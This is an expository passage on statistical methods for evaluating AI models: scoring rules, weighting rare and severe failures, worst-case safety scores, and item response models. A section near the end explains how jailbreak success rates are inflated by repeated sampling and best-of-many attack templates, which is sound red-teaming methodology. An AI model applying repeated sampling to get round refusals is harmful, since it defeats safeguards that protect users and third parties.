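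Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss against the threshold, which they call a *Murphy diagram*. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper rule. If the curves cross, as they do here at 1%, which forecaster scores better depends on the rule. On real data, the evaluator only needs to check a finite number of thresholds.

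If two forecasts are always on the same side of the true probability, the closer one has the better expected score under every proper rule. A forecast of 3% beats 15% when the truth is 1%, however the evaluator weights the thresholds. A and B are on opposite sides of the true probability, so their ranking can depend on the weighting.

Having more information can also make one evaluator better than another under every proper rule. Suppose one evaluator knows only the topic of each conversation, another has read all of it, and each reports the correct probability given what she knows. The one who read more wins on average, a result that Ehm and colleagues credit to Holzmann and Eulert (2014). Ehm and colleagues also cite work by Tsyplakov showing that a forecaster who makes ideal use of some information beats anyone who uses the same information badly.

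Real forecasters seldom meet these conditions. According to *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026), the economist Patton showed that rankings can differ when a forecast comes from a wrong model, when it contains estimation error, or when each forecaster has information the other lacks. *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (2021), a paper on financial risk, calls imperfect forecasts the more realistic case. *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* (2024) concludes that propriety is only a minimal requirement when choosing a score.

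An evaluator who knows how harmful a miss and a false alarm are can choose the rule that matches. If she doesn't know this, she can at least choose the rule before seeing which models it favours. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends fixing the rule before looking at the data and telling the forecasters what it is.

### Rare failures and wrong labels

The average Brier score also gives very little credit for predicting rare failures well, as the earlier example from Paleka and colleagues showed. A forecaster who always reports the true base rate $b$ has an expected score of $b(1-b)$, so that is the most anyone can gain by knowing more. The maximum gain is 0.25 on a question with a probability of one half, but about 0.001 on a question about a one-in-a-thousand failure. Predicting 250 such rare-failure questions perfectly would improve the total about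 as much as predicting one coin toss.

The logarithmic score is only somewhat less lopsided. Perfect foresight improves it by 0.693 on the coin toss and 0.0079 on the rare failure, a ratio of about 88 to 1. Switching rules therefore wouldn't let a single average measure performance on both adequately. Separate averages for common and rare failures would, but the average for rare failures would need a very large sample.

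When some labels are wrong, overstating such low probabilities improves a forecaster's expected score, but how far a forecaster can exaggerate and still gain depends on the scoring rule. Paleka and colleagues give an error rate of 1% to 5% for an automated system that looks up how forecasting questions turned out, and Polymarket, a betting site, has repeatedly settled questions wrongly. The table uses the earlier example of a 0.1% risk and a judge who is wrong 2% of the time.

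| Forecast | Logarithmic score, correct labels | Logarithmic score, 2% wrong | Brier score, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the truth) | 0.008 | 0.146 | 0.0209 |
| 5% | 0.054 | 0.113 | 0.0214 |

With correct labels, the honest forecaster easily beats one who exaggerates the risk fiftyfold. With 2% of labels wrong, the exaggerator wins under the logarithmic score, because it penalizes the honest forecaster heavily when the judge wrongly marks harmless cases as failures. The honest forecaster still wins narrowly under the Brier score.

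Paleka and colleagues prove a related result for questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, a forecaster can improve her expected logarithmic score by keeping her forecasts between $t$ and $1-t$, and the best value is $t = 2\eta/(1+2\eta)$. At a 2% error rate, $t$ is about 3.8%. Such a forecaster could never forecast a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, which is often what people need to know from a safety forecast.

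### Better models with worse forecasts

Progress in AI can appear to improve forecasts under one proper score and worsen them under another. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compares the forecasts of about thirty language models with their general ability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of many benchmarks.

The researchers took the questions from computer games of Freeciv, in which AI players build rival empires. They stopped each game partway, gave the models a written report on the state of the world and asked about later turns. They used the Brier score for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Romans would have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. Matching questions asked for the amount itself. The models answered these with five percentiles of a probability distribution, from the 10th to the 90th, and the researchers scored the answers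 with the CRPS. A positive correlation in the table means that more capable models forecast better.

| What they scored | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, Brier score (27 models) | +0.45 |
| Matching amounts, nearest turns, CRPS | +0.67 |
| Matching amounts, furthest turns, CRPS (28 models) | −0.42 |
| Four amounts that often fall, CRPS, furthest turns | −0.50 |
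| The same four amounts, Brier score derived from the same forecasts | +0.50 |

The forecasts in the last two rows were identical, so the wording of the questions cannot be the cause. The 95% interval for −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so it only just excludes zero.

Suppose a disease has 100 cases, and the number later falls to 80. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of 80 cases and a 60% chance of 200. Another gave a 50% chance of 80 and a 50% chance of 1,000. The second has the better Brier score on whether cases would rise, 0.25 against 0.36, but a much worse CRPS, 230 against 43. The CRPS combines the Brier scores at every threshold, so it reflects how far the forecast was from the outcome, which the Brier score at a single threshold does not.

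Merrill and colleagues blame overconfidence that growth will continue. More capable models detect a growing trend more reliably and raise the top of their range to follow it, but they hardly move the bottom. When the growth breaks, the top is far too high. The correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the nearest turns to −0.57 at the furthest.

They tested this explanation on 50 simulated epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed them, and found a correlation of −0.62. When they replaced the exponential growth with steady growth and kept the sudden fall, the correlation was +0.61, so the fall alone does not explain the result. In a separate test on Meta's Llama 3.1, increasing the model's size and adding the training that turns a raw model into an assistant each made forecasts of crashes worse.

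The results from real history need more caution. Merrill and colleagues found negative correlations for Covid-19 cases (−0.54), American house prices before the crash (−0.67) and prices during hyperinflation (−0.59). But they chose these three examples because the growth was known to have ended, and this selection on outcomes favours forecasters who are slow to notice growth. They acknowledge that the examples can't be used to estimate how often models fail this way in deployment.

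The measles series are the better test, because they include every American season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data, whether the outbreak was mild or severe. The Freeciv questions also avoid this kind of selection. Over 1,339 measles series, the correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.42 sixteen weeks ahead, while the Brier score showed no clear trend. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no reversal.

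Telling the models what they were forecasting improved their Covid-19 forecasts but not their hyperinflation forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6's response on 1980s Brazilian prices mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize them, but its central forecast was about seven million times too high. The CRPS has no upper limit, so a few errors like this can dominate an average.

Both scores are valid, but they suit different decisions. Somebody who only needs to know whether an epidemic will grow should prefer the more capable models, while somebody ordering hospital beds for the worst case should check the upper range of those models' forecasts before relying on them. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting a score for the whole distribution, or Brier scores at several high thresholds, alongside the usual single score.

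### Training on different proper rules

Different proper rules can also produce different forecasters when developers use them as training rewards. Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, once with each of five strictly proper rules as the reward, and kept everything else the same. They tested the resulting models on 965 other questions, taking five forecasts for each.

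Two of their rewards, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), come from choosing the threshold weights directly. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, peaking at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight on probabilities near one half. The spherical score is another standard proper rule. Lower is better in every column.

| Reward used in training | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
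| Logarithmic | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| None (original model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

The logarithmic and Brier scores rank the models in the same order except for the top two, each of which does best on the score it was trained on. This change in order is fragile, because the top two models' Brier scores differ by 0.0005 and the table reports one training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three runs for each of these two rewards, small differences in overall performance depended on the run.

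All five rules have the same ideal forecast, but a model trained for 200 steps does not reach it, and the rules differ in how strongly they correct each mistake. For every question, the model wrote eight forecasts, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If the event happened, the gap in logarithmic score between forecasts of 1% and 10% is almost 13 times the gap between 50% and 60%. Under the Brier score, it is about twice as large. The logarithmic reward therefore pushes the model much harder than the Brier reward does against giving very low probabilities to events that happen.

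Turtel and colleagues also estimated where the improvements came from. The Brier-trained model seemed to make better use of relevant information, while the log-trained model's forecasts had less random variation, and this difference persisted in the repeated runs. Random variation matters less to a user who averages many forecasts than to one who acts on a single forecast. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software produced the questions.

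Calibration error is not a proper score, so the calibration column needs separate treatment. Paleka and colleagues describe a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no idea who will win. Another gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%, and one of the five wins. Her calibration looks poor because 20% of her 10% forecasts came true, yet she has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) and the better logarithmic score.

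### Models that answered different questions

The comparisons so far assume that all forecasters predict the same events. This assumption often fails when benchmarks keep adding questions, because an older model may have answered easier ones than its successor. The usual fix is to adjust for difficulty using a reference forecaster who answered both sets.

| | Model A, easy questions | Model B, hard questions |
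|---|---|---|
| Model's Brier score | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Reference forecaster's score on the same questions | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Improvement in points | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Improvement as a share of the reference score | 40% | 20% |

A has the better raw score and the larger proportional gain over the reference, but B has the larger gain in points. Adjusting for difficulty removes an unfair comparison, but the evaluator must still choose between proportional gain and gain in points, and that choice can reverse the ranking.

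There is a good reason to prefer subtraction. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that adding or subtracting an amount that depends only on the outcome and other people's forecasts preserves the incentive for honesty. Dividing by such an amount can destroy that incentive, because the divisor may change with the outcome and so weight the penalties by outcome.

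Suppose the reference forecaster gives a failure a 10% chance. Her Brier score is 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. If the evaluator divides each forecaster's score on a question by the reference forecaster's score on it, squared error on an uneventful case counts 81 times as much as squared error on a failure. A forecaster who also believes the chance is 10% then gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.14%. A benchmark that adjusted scores this way would reward forecasters for understating the risk of rare failures.

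The reference could be the average forecast of human traders. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may find and copy that average, so they propose measuring how much better the model is than the crowd. Subtracting the crowd's score from the model's does this, and a model that only copies the crowd gets a difference of zero.

Adjusting scores cannot make up for a narrow choice of questions. ForecastBench tests models on events whose outcomes are not yet known. In the breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reprint, just over half of its 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts and followed one of two templates, such as whether a country would have more of some kind of violence than its recent average. A high overall score would largely reflect skill at one kind of forecast.

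### Contests with a single winner

A proper rule rewards honesty when the forecaster wants the best expected score, but many forecasters want to come first. Witkowski and colleagues describe two people who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens. By her own estimate, this quadruples her chance of winning to 80%, but it worsens her expected score.

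People do act on this incentive. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, run on the data-science site Kaggle, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Public leaderboards of forecasting models give developers a similar reason to gamble if ranking first brings customers.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. A contest has only a few possible winners, while a forecaster can report any number between 0 and 1, so small changes to her report often make no difference to who wins. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and the Brier score, each forecaster's chance is one half plus half the amount by which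 her score beats her rival's. In the example, the lottery gives the first forecaster about a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

The drawback is that, with the same numbers, a lottery over one event hardly favours the better forecaster. A second version holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches certainty. This version encourages honest forecasts only if learning the outcome of one event wouldn't change a forecaster's view of the others. Failures of the same AI model often share a cause, so they often don't meet this condition.

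Even when every forecaster is honest, the winner of a large contest may not be among the best. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous 2019) simulated contests in which 300 forecasters, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. In a contest between two, the more accurate forecaster usually won. For example, one with no error beat one with a typical error of 10 points 87% of the time. But the winner among all 300 most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

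The best forecasters fail to win because they all report nearly the true probabilities. They therefore get nearly the same score, and together they have about as many chances of a lucky result as one person. Less accurate forecasters err in different directions, and some happen to err towards what occurred. Suppose there are 100 events, each with a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster has a total Brier score of 25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% has an expected total of 26 but beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With twenty such people in the contest, there is a 96% chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster.

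The paradox weakened when Aldous gave every contestant a larger error. With typical errors between 15 and 45 points, more accurate forecasters won more often, although the winners were still not concentrated among the very best. Aldous considers his assumption of independent errors unrealistic, because people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. Language models trained on similar data probably share errors too, which would make a weaker model less likely to win by luck.

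Evidence from real contests also suggests that winning isn't just luck. Aldous quotes a 2015 account of a multi-year forecasting tournament whose organizers put each year's top performers into elite teams. Those forecasters stayed accurate for two more years, over hundreds of new questions. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average.

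## How should pass-fail and graded results be weighted into one score?

Separate averages keep common failures from hiding rare ones, but a developer choosing between two models must still decide how much weight to give each average. Suppose hard requests, such as carefully written jailbreak attempts, make up 0.1% of a service's traffic. Model A fails 20% of the hard requests and 0.05% of the others. Model B fails 10% of the hard requests and 0.2% of the others. The table shows the average result over a million requests.

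| Model | Failures on 1,000 hard requests | Failures on 999,000 others | All failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 500 | 700 | 0.07% |
| B | 100 | 1,998 | 2,098 | 0.21% |

B has the better hard-case score, but A fails a third as often as B overall. The totals count every failure equally, but a hard failure may do more harm than an ordinary one. If a hard failure counts $w$ times as much, A's weighted total is $200w + 500$ and B's is $100w + 1{,}998$, so B's is lower when $w$ is above about 15.

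The share of hard requests matters in much the same way. If that share is $h$, B is ahead when

$$w \cdot \frac{h}{1-h} > \frac{0.2\% - 0.05\%}{20\% - 10\%} = 0.015.$$

Doubling the severity weight therefore has almost the same effect as doubling the share of hard requests. If attackers discovered the service and hard requests rose to 2% of traffic, B would be ahead even with $w = 1$. A model is ahead under every choice of weights only if it fails less often on both kinds of request.

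An evaluator who doesn't choose weights still applies them, because a plain failure rate counts every test request equally. On a test with equal numbers of hard and ordinary requests, that rate is 10.0% for A and 5.1% for B. Ordinary requests outnumber hard ones by 999 to 1 in real traffic, so the rate counts a hard failure, relative to an ordinary one, 999 times as heavily as traffic would justify.

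### Reweighting by the chance of selection

An evaluator who knows how likely each request was to enter the test can correct for the selection. Suppose she has a log of a million requests and tests the models on all 1,000 hard ones and a random 10,000 of the others. On average, A fails 205 of these 11,000 requests and B fails 120, so B looks better. But each ordinary request in the sample represents 99.9 requests in the log. Counting each ordinary failure 99.9 times gives A $200 + 5 \times 99.9$, or about 700 failures, and B 2,098, which are the totals in the first table.

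In general, let $s_i$ be the chance that item $i$ enters the sample, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the model fails it and 0 if not. The estimated failure rate for a pool of $N$ items is

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{s_i}.$$

An item contributes $y_i/s_i$ with probability $s_i$ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is $y_i$ regardless of its chance of selection. This removes the covariance between selection and failure that caused the reversals described earlier. Horvitz and Thompson published the method in 1952.

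If $s_i$ is zero, the item never contributes, whatever its weight. Suppose the evaluator's log omits the 2% of traffic that is not in English, and A fails 10% of those requests while B fails its usual 0.21%. A's true failure rate is then about 0.27%, worse than B's, but the estimate from the reweighted sample is still 0.07%.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) states the same condition for *importance sampling*, in which the evaluator draws more cases from areas where failures are common. The reweighted estimate is unbiased only if every case that could fail has some chance of being drawn. The paper's method includes some draws from the ordinary distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from it, every case in that distribution can be drawn, and no draw can have a weight above 10.

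A set made only of prompts that a reference model failed breaks this condition for every prompt that model always passes. For prompts it fails occasionally, the chance of selection is the model's failure rate on that prompt, which may be tiny and may never have been measured. Dividing every model's score by one factor, as OpenAI does with its fairness test, is a poor substitute because the right factor can differ between models. In the running example, the hard-case failure rate is about 286 times the overall rate for A but only 48 times for B.

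Small chances of selection also make the estimate noisy. If the evaluator had sampled 1,000 ordinary requests instead of 10,000, each would count 999 times. A would have a 61% chance of failing none of them, which would give an estimate of 0.02%. A single failure would raise the estimate to 0.12%.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the problem for a method that samples from a version of the target model altered to fail more often. In one batch, the altered model failed in 124 of 1,024 responses. The evaluator can reweight each failure by how likely the target model was to write the same response. But a few failures may carry most of the weight, and the batch may miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. The paper therefore uses the reweighted figure only to check an estimate based on different assumptions.

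When the altered sampling covers the right failures, it can greatly reduce the number of responses needed. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used importance sampling with 1,000 responses per request and mostly matched ordinary estimates from 10,000. Testers can also change their sampling as they learn where a model fails. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting in this setting to estimate the chance of failures that testing has not yet found.

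Evaluators often have to estimate each question's chance of selection, and reweighting with those estimates can leave much of the bias in place. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, which sometimes use only questions the model answered correctly. In one experiment, the pass rate was 50.7% over all questions and about 58% over the correctly answered ones. Reweighting with each question's chance of a correct answer, estimated from its number of steps, lowered the second figure only to 56.4%. This removed 23% of the gap, and a more flexible estimate removed 34%.

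The correction assumes that, among questions with the same number of steps, getting the answer right is unrelated to passing the faithfulness test. That assumption was presumably false. The researchers could see the remaining error only because they also had the result for all questions, which an evaluator with only a hard-case set would not have.

### Weighting by how common each kind of request is

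Many safety tests report a failure rate for each category of harm, and evaluators can weight these rates by *prevalence*, the share of real requests in each category. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse in each category by that category's prevalence. It illustrates this with Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from the WildChat collection of public chats.

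| Category | Requests refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per 100,000 of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last two figures in the final column are recalculated because the paper's printed values, equivalent to 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, do not follow from its other columns. The recalculated order matches the paper's appendix, which describes exposure to sexual content as much higher than exposure to violence.

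The refusal rates differ by at most 17 points, but the estimated number of unrefused requests differs by a factor of about 800. Sexual content accounts for 85% of the total. A developer who wanted fewer bad replies would start there, although the model refuses violent requests less reliably.

The multiplication assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts in the same category. If the benchmark prompts are harder than users' requests, the estimate will be too high. Measuring refusal rates in ordinary use avoids this assumption. Yu and colleagues also warn that WildChat is a biased sample of users.

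They say that this calibration preserves the ranking of models. That is true within one category, because the evaluator multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but not necessarily for a total over several categories. A and B rank in opposite orders on hard and ordinary requests, so which model has the better total depends on how common each kind of request is.

Weighting by prevalence can also change what a score measures. In a separate demonstration, Yu and colleagues estimated the harm that assistants might do in conversations with American teenagers about mental health. They multiplied the number of conversations by the severity of the situation and by how far the reply fell short of good practice. For suicide attempts that caused injury, the estimated harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5.

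Most of this difference comes from the number of users. Sol has an estimated 46,200 such conversations a month and Sonnet 2,300, and both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. Dividing each model's burden by its number of conversations gives about 0.34 for Sol and 0.52 for Sonnet, which reverses the order. A regulator deciding which service to inspect first needs the total burden, but a school choosing an assistant for its pupils needs the burden per conversation.

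### Weighting by severity

A severity weight measures how much worse one kind of failure is than another. An evaluator may find it hard to set an exact weight, but to choose between A and B, they only need to judge whether a hard failure is more than 15 times as bad as an ordinary one. B is clearly the better choice if the hard requests are for help with weapons and the ordinary failures are rude jokes, and A is if both kinds of failure are rude jokes. Publishing the break-even weight of 15 lets readers who disagree about severity draw their own conclusions.

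Money is one way to put different harms on a common scale. Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly legal cost of copyright violations for a platform that handles about 3.6 million requests a year using GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply the number of requests by the share that are jailbreak attempts (1%), the failure rate (0.6%), the share of violations that lead to legal action (0.2%), and a typical award ($31,591). The result is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000. They present it as an illustration, partly because they have no figure for the share of jailbreak attempts that concern copyright.

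The typical award is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, but the expected cost depends on the ordinary average, which a few very large awards raise. Yu and colleagues put the high end at about $2.9 million. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average is roughly 13 times the typical award, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000. Any severity weight should likewise reflect the average harm from a kind of failure, including the rare disasters.

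Some evaluators weight items by difficulty rather than severity. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021) tried this in *How Robust are Model Rankings* on ten models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Giving more weight to reviews with few superficial clues to the answer changed the rank of eight models, and giving more weight to reviews unlike the training data changed the rank of nine. They conclude that the right ranking depends on the application. For instance, a factory robot that rarely meets unfamiliar situations can be judged by plain accuracy.

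Difficulty weights make sense for a user who expects difficult cases. But a request isn't more harmful just because it is hard for models, so these weights shouldn't be used to measure severity.

### Turning severity levels into numbers

On a graded test, the average score depends on the number the evaluator assigns to each level. Suppose every response from model A gets level 3 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, while 60% of model B's responses get level 1 and 40% get level 5.

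| Numbers given to levels 1 to 5 | A's average | B's average | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.6 | B |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 | 7 | A |

Both scales put the levels in the same order, but they space them differently. The step from level 4 to level 5 is the same size as the step from level 1 to level 2 on the ordinary 1-to-5 scale, and eight times as large on the doubling scale. A is safer whenever the step from level 3 to level 5 is more than 1.5 times as large as the step from level 1 to level 3.

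To see when the numbers don't matter, let $v_k$ be the number for level $k$ on a scale with $K$ levels. The average can be written as

$$v_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{K} (v_k - v_{k-1})\,P(\text{level} \ge k).$$

Each step $v_k - v_{k-1}$ is positive because higher levels are worse. If model A is no more likely than model B to reach level $k$ or above, for every $k$, then A's average can't be higher than B's under any numbering that keeps the order. Statisticians call this *first-order stochastic dominance*. If A is more likely than B to reach level $k$ or above for even one $k$, some numbering that keeps the order will give A the higher average.

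| Model | Level 2 or above | Level 3 or above | Level 4 or above | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

B does better at the lower two thresholds and A at the upper two, so the evaluator has to decide how the sizes of the steps compare. Sometimes it is enough to judge that the steps never shrink towards the top. If B got level 5 half the time, for example, A would be at least as safe on every such scale. If developers published the share of responses at or above each level, readers could apply their own numbers.

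Benchmark designers seldom explain the numbers they use. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or only on pass-fail rates and just 36 distinguished levels of severity. Only 14 of those 36 gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. In their own teenage mental-health test, Yu and colleagues used experts' judgments to convert four levels into 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the difference between the top two levels is six times the difference between the bottom two.

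*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that averaging ordered grades as if they were evenly spaced can systematically reverse comparisons, and that more data won't fix this. It recommends the *many-facet Rasch model*, which doesn't assume equal spacing. It estimates how capable each AI model is, how hard each item is, how strict each judge is and how hard it is to move from one grade to the next. But the estimated spacing depends on how often responses reach each grade, not on how much harm they do, so a team still has to decide for itself whether a 5 is twice or eight times as bad as a 4.

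### Average or worst case

An evaluator can also ignore frequency and score each item by the model's worst response. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard that lets readers switch between the average and the worst case. It covers 18 models and the four risk categories in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

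The team took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They ran each item as published, in four altered forms (reworded, for example, or in a different tone), and within an invented workplace scenario with documents and a conversation history. They left the published form out of the final score because models might have seen it in training. In the "average", the scenario counts as much as the four altered forms together. The "worst case" takes each item's lowest score across these versions, then averages over all items.

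Every model's score fell, by between 14 and 37 points out of 100. The table shows some of the models that changed places.

| Model | Average | Rank of 18 | Worst case | Rank of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 4 | 65.4 | 5 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 5 | 65.9 | 4 |
| GLM 5 | 82.9 | 6 | 61.4 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3 | 7 | 61.9 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 11 | 35.8 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 12 | 50.3 | 11 |

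The swaps near the top involve differences of about two points or less. Llama's fall is more informative because its average was almost the same as Gemma's, but its worst-case score was 14 points lower. An inconsistent model would show this pattern. Suppose one model always fails the same 10% of items, while another has a 10% chance of failing each version of every item. Both average 90%. With five versions per item, the worst-case score is 90% for the first model but 59% for the second.

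Taking the lowest score also magnifies mistakes in the test. A reviewer who compared a sample of altered items with the originals found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% did in the manipulation category. One badly altered version can determine an item's worst-case score, whereas averaging would reduce its effect. Adding more versions can lower the worst-case score but never raise it, so two worst-case results are comparable only if the evaluators tried the same versions.

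The dashboard can also combine the safety score $s$ with a general capability score $c$, using the formula $s^{1-w}(100-c)^w$, where the reader chooses $w$. Suppose one model scores 85 for safety and 50 for capability, and another scores 70 and 20. The first ranks higher at $w = 0$, but the second ranks higher once $w$ exceeds about 0.29. In a survey of 21 people who explored the dashboard, 14 said they understood how switching between average and worst case could affect the interpretation of a ranking, but only 10 said they understood what the scores do not represent.

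Which score to use depends on the decision. The table applies four of them to A and B from the start of the section.

| Way of combining results | A | B | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the hard and ordinary failure rates | 10.0% | 5.1% | Checking whether one model has changed on a fixed test |
| Prevalence weights | 0.07% | 0.21% | Estimating how many failures users will meet |
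| Prevalence weights, with a hard failure counting 100 times | 20.5 points per 1,000 requests | 12.0 points per 1,000 requests | Choosing a model when some failures do much more harm |
| Worst category | 20% | 10% | Enforcing a limit that no category may exceed, or planning for attackers who look for the weakest point |

### When attack success rates are comparable

The last row uses a model's failure rate on hard requests to measure how well it resists attackers, but attackers can try again. Suppose A always fails the same 20% of hard requests and never fails the rest, while B has a 10% chance of failing each hard request on every attempt. The attacker's success rate against A stays at 20% however many attempts they make, while the rate against B rises from 10% after one attempt to 27% after three and 65% after ten. So B is safer than A only against attackers who stop after one or two attempts.

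Published comparisons sometimes mix the two. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported an 89% success rate for its new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The older attack adds a string of characters to the request, refines that string over 500 steps and then draws one response. The new attack leaves the request unchanged and draws eight responses under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. A scoring model then chooses the most promising of the 392 responses.

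Repetition alone can produce a rate that high. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a forbidden response each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests. For most settings, the success rate on one attempt stayed near 20%, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings made word choice more random. More requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, which barely changes the success rate on one attempt but greatly raises the chance of at least one success in 49.

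They also tested Llama 2 7B on 160 requests from another study, without any attack technique. Drawing 50 responses to each request, with a very random sampling setting, produced at least one success for 83% of the requests, compared with the 31% the other study reported for a single attempt. The best of that study's 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with multiple attempts allowed, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that anyone proposing a new jailbreak should first show that it beats repeating the plain request.

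Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. First, the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which rules out comparing success in one attempt with success in 392. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity, so the requests must really be harmful and the judge must not make more mistakes on one model than on another.

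Requests often fall short of this standard. One of the 160 asks how creators of adult content manage their online presence, which a model could answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model that answered such requests helpfully would look unsafe.

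They make a similar objection to comparing one model's success rates across categories of harm. If a test's prompts about adult content are easy and its prompts about crime are difficult, the difference in success rates may reflect the prompts alone. The comparison works as a description of ordinary use if each set of prompts resembles what users send in that category.

Choosing the best of many attack prompts also inflates success rates. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 attack templates on the same 100 requests and reports the most successful. If each template has a true success rate of 10% and they succeed independently, the best will typically appear to succeed about 17% of the time. Testing the winning template on new requests removes this inflation, just as choosing hard cases with one set of runs and scoring on another does.

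A red team that only wants to show that an attack can work doesn't need these conditions, because one genuine success is enough.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Reweighting needs to know how the test items were chosen. *Item response models* take a different approach and estimate how difficult the items are from the responses themselves. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that model $m$ passes item $i$ is

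$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. The *discrimination* $a_i$ says how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. Software finds the values that best fit all the responses at once.

Suppose model X passes 90% of an easy set and model Y passes 60% of a hard set. Their scores aren't directly comparable, but each can be compared with model Z, which passed 80% of the easy set and 30% of the hard one. On the easy set, X's odds of passing are 9 to 1 and Z's are 4 to 1, so X's are 2.25 times as high. On the hard set, Y's odds are 1.5 to 1 and Z's are 0.43 to 1, so Y's are 3.5 times as high. If every item has the same discrimination, these ratios hold at any difficulty, so Y is the more capable model despite its lower score.

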